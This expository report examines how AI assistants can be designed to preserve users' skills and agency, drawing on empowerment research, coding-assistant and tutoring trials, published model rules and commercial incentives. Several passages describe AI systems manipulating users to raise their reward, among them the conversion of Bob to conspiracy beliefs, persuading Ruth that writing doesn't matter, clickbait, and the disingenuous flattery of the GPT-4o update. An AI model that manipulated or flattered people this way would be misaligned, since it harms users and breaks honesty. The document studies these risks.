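*A* is the person's action, *s* is the current situation and *S*⁺ is a later one. *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about *S*⁺. Someone equally likely to press any of four buttons, each opening a different door, has an empowerment of 2 bits. If all four buttons open the same door, the empowerment is 0.

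*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, over a long enough horizon, an assistant's empowerment objective sets a lower bound on a measure of how well the person achieves their goals. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all possible outcomes. Real goals are not spread evenly, so an assistant might work to preserve options that its user would never take.

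*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Writing the predictable parts has little influence on what the program becomes, so the assistant should write those and stop where the programmer has a real choice. The researchers therefore trained it on the longest continuation whose total probability, as estimated by a language model, stayed above a threshold.

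Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30. The running product is 0.95, then 0.90, 0.86 and 0.26, so the assistant suggests three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

In a trial with 18 programmers, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to an untrained one that suggested up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But it also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and each was about half as long, so the programmers may just have liked shorter, less frequent suggestions. Ellis and colleagues used only competitive programming problems and did not test anyone's unaided skill afterwards.

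Such a test would matter because empowerment measures a person's control only while the assistant is there. A programmer could gain control over what the software does while losing the ability to write it alone. The predictability of code is also a poor guide to whether a beginner should skip writing it. An expert loses little by letting the assistant write a routine loop, but a beginner may need to write it to learn how loops work.

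Giving one person more control can also take it from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. They simulated assistants that moved boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursued other goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the conditions. The simulated bystanders never adapted or complained, so these rates are weak evidence about real offices. But on the same layouts, the rate changed greatly with the assistant's objective, which suggests that developers could reduce the harm by choosing a different objective.

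### Hints, attempts and study modes

Changing the interface costs less than retraining a model. In the Turkish trial, it prevented the drop in exam scores seen with GPT Base but did not produce a gain. Products can also prompt users for their own attempt before helping, or combine such features in a study mode that users switch on.

These designs can have side effects. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, some people saw only the AI's explanations and had to reach the decision themselves. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations. But they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong, perhaps because people who had thought about a misleading explanation found it convincing. The evidence for the learning gain is fairly weak, because a comparison of all six versions in the experiment found no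 overall difference in learning.

Letting people ask for help affects them unequally. When the AI's recommendation was behind a button, people with a high need for cognition opened it 52 per cent of the time, and the others 21 per cent. The button was meant to arouse curiosity, but many of the others in effect had no AI.

Whether an optional study mode works depends on who uses it and for how long. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, people who mainly took answers from the AI did 11 percentage points worse on the final problems than on their own pretest, while people who asked for hints did 5 points better. Comparing each group with its pretest is more informative than comparing final scores alone, but people chose how to use the AI, so moving answer-seekers into a hint mode might not make them use hints well. They could type a random number as their "attempt" or switch the mode off.

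The Turkish trial doesn't show whether a study mode helps people learn when an ordinary chat window is one click away, because GPT Tutor had no answer mode to switch to. A useful trial would offer a study mode to randomly chosen people, include everyone offered it in the results whether or not they used it, and test all participants later without AI.

### Written rules

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec.

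In principle, a written rule can make distinctions that a thumbs-up rating can't, such as between a working programmer who needs a finished script and a student who needs to learn to write one. When their requests look the same, a rule could require the model to ask which kind of help the person needs, though that would annoy the programmer.

Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's intentions. OpenAI argues that people need this clarity to identify and question how AI treats them. But published rules are not evidence that models follow them. Anthropic says that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". OpenAI has begun collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle in the Model Spec.

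The GPT-4o update shows how rules can fail. OpenAI already used the Model Spec, which included honesty among its principles, as the starting point for shaping behaviour, yet the company called the updated model's support for users "disingenuous". When a written principle and a reward signal conflict, the released model may follow the reward signal unless somebody tests for this before launch.

Models may also follow some principles more firmly than others. In the ImpactBench conversation about a psychology essay, Claude stopped trying to draw out the student's own ideas but kept refusing to invent citations. One conversation can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason to test each principle separately and under pressure. Even if a model followed every principle perfectly, it would still take a trial to show that the principles are good for people.

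### The incentive to change the person

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to train AI systems using measurements of how users change. This would let training respond to harms that develop slowly, but a system rewarded for a person's later state can raise its reward by changing the person instead of serving them better.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. An AI system can show him conspiracy content, which would turn him into a believer, or do nothing. Bob values the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he values each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, then showing him conspiracies for *n* steps earns a total of

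−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100*n* − 200

The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 800 after ten. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction over more than two steps will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start. It will do so even without hostile intent, because a converted Bob is easier to please.

A more ordinary version of this problem could arise with Ruth. If the developer trained her AI to make her content with her writing a year from now, the AI could help her practise or persuade her that writing doesn't matter. Persuading her might be quicker, and she would sincerely say she was content.

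Optimising over a shorter period removes some of these incentives, because the system has no time to gain from changing people, but it can create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts users today but later makes them trust the platform less. A system that optimises only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one that optimises over a longer period may not.

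They compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users' preferences change, and find a serious flaw in each. The table shows four of the objectives.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | An early objection counts for little against years of later approval |
| The person's at the end | The system can ignore earlier objections and shape the final verdict |
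| The person's at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Every version of the person's | The system may be unable to do anything at all |

The second row shows a problem with delayed feedback. When people are asked months later whether an AI helped them, they may have changed, and their answers reflect who they are by then. Liang and colleagues' shopping task largely avoids this problem because the requirement stays fixed and whether the product meets it is a matter of fact.

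The last row describes the paper's own most cautious proposal, which allows a system to influence people only if every version of them, before and after the influence, would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves doing nothing as the only option. It would also rule out much good teaching, if a pupil who hates practice would never have agreed to it.

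*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the amount of influence instead. Let *D*ₜ be the difference at time *t* between a person's preferences with the system and what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The system must keep each single shift below a maximum, δ, and the total below a budget, *B*:

*D*ₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Σ*D*ₜ ≤ *B*

These limits would prevent a rapid conversion like Bob's without forbidding all change. But nobody can observe what one person's preferences would have been without the system. A holdout group of people who don't use it could provide an average, but not an estimate for Bob. The limits also apply equally to a student who comes to love mathematics and a user who comes to love conspiracy theories, so somebody still has to decide how much influence is acceptable in each setting.

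The danger depends partly on what the reward measures. A system can raise a satisfaction score by lowering someone's standards, but changing what they want won't enable them to solve unfamiliar fraction problems. Rewarding unaided test results is therefore safer in this respect than rewarding reported wellbeing, though the system could still pressure people into practising more than they would choose, or teach them only what the test covers.

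### Would anyone choose the harder tool?

Companies that solved these technical problems would still face commercial pressures. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward quick, easy conversations. They also argue that companies rarely measure longer-run outcomes and struggle to turn them into the frequent signals that training needs. A company that charges by use also loses revenue when its customers learn to manage without its product.

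Experiments give mixed hints about what users would accept. Most participants given AI in Liu and colleagues' second trial mainly wanted answers. But the programmers in Ellis and colleagues' trial preferred an assistant that did less, and Buçinca and colleagues found no sign that people who learned more enjoyed the task less. These were all short studies, so they don't show whether people would pay for a tool that made them work harder, or keep using it on a busy day.

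The shopping experiment suggests that a company can sometimes serve people better with little loss in immediate ratings. The chatbot trained with hindsight lost only 0.05 points in those ratings and was more than a point ahead once people knew the outcome. A shop would soon notice if customers returned 64 per cent of their televisions. Lost skill is harder to see, so a company that prevents it may get no credit. People can also misjudge how much they have learned. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, participants with a high need for cognition thought they had learned less from the learning version than from the accuracy version, although the test showed no difference.

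Demand for AI systems that build or maintain users' skills is likely to be strongest among buyers who are harmed when those skills decline. A school has an obvious reason to pay for learning, and so does a hospital whose doctors must work safely when the software fails. An employer has less reason if its staff will soon leave, as in the example of the two tools.

A company could offer both hints and answers and let users choose, which also reduces the objection of paternalism. It would still have to pick a default. It could randomly give half of its new users hints by default and the other half answers, with a visible switch for both, and record how many people in each group changed the setting and how many cancelled. The company would then know the commercial cost of making hints the default. Testing both groups later without AI would show what the hints had achieved.

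Employers can act without waiting for the companies that sell the tools. Suppose the insurance office has 20 trainees and asks each of them to decide ten claims a month unaided. If they get about 70 per cent right, the office could use a quarter's 600 claims to estimate the team's accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a 10-point fall. An estimate from one trainee's 30 claims would be precise only to within about 16 points, so the office shouldn't use it to judge individuals. If the tool would have got 90 per cent right, each trainee would make about two extra mistakes a month, which a colleague would need to catch before the decisions went out.

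The office could report this figure beside the number of claims decided, so that a manager who chose a tool for its output would also see what happened to the team's skill. It could also pay the supplier partly according to the unaided score. This would give the supplier a commercial reason to teach the team, but also a reason to favour the kinds of claim the office tested.
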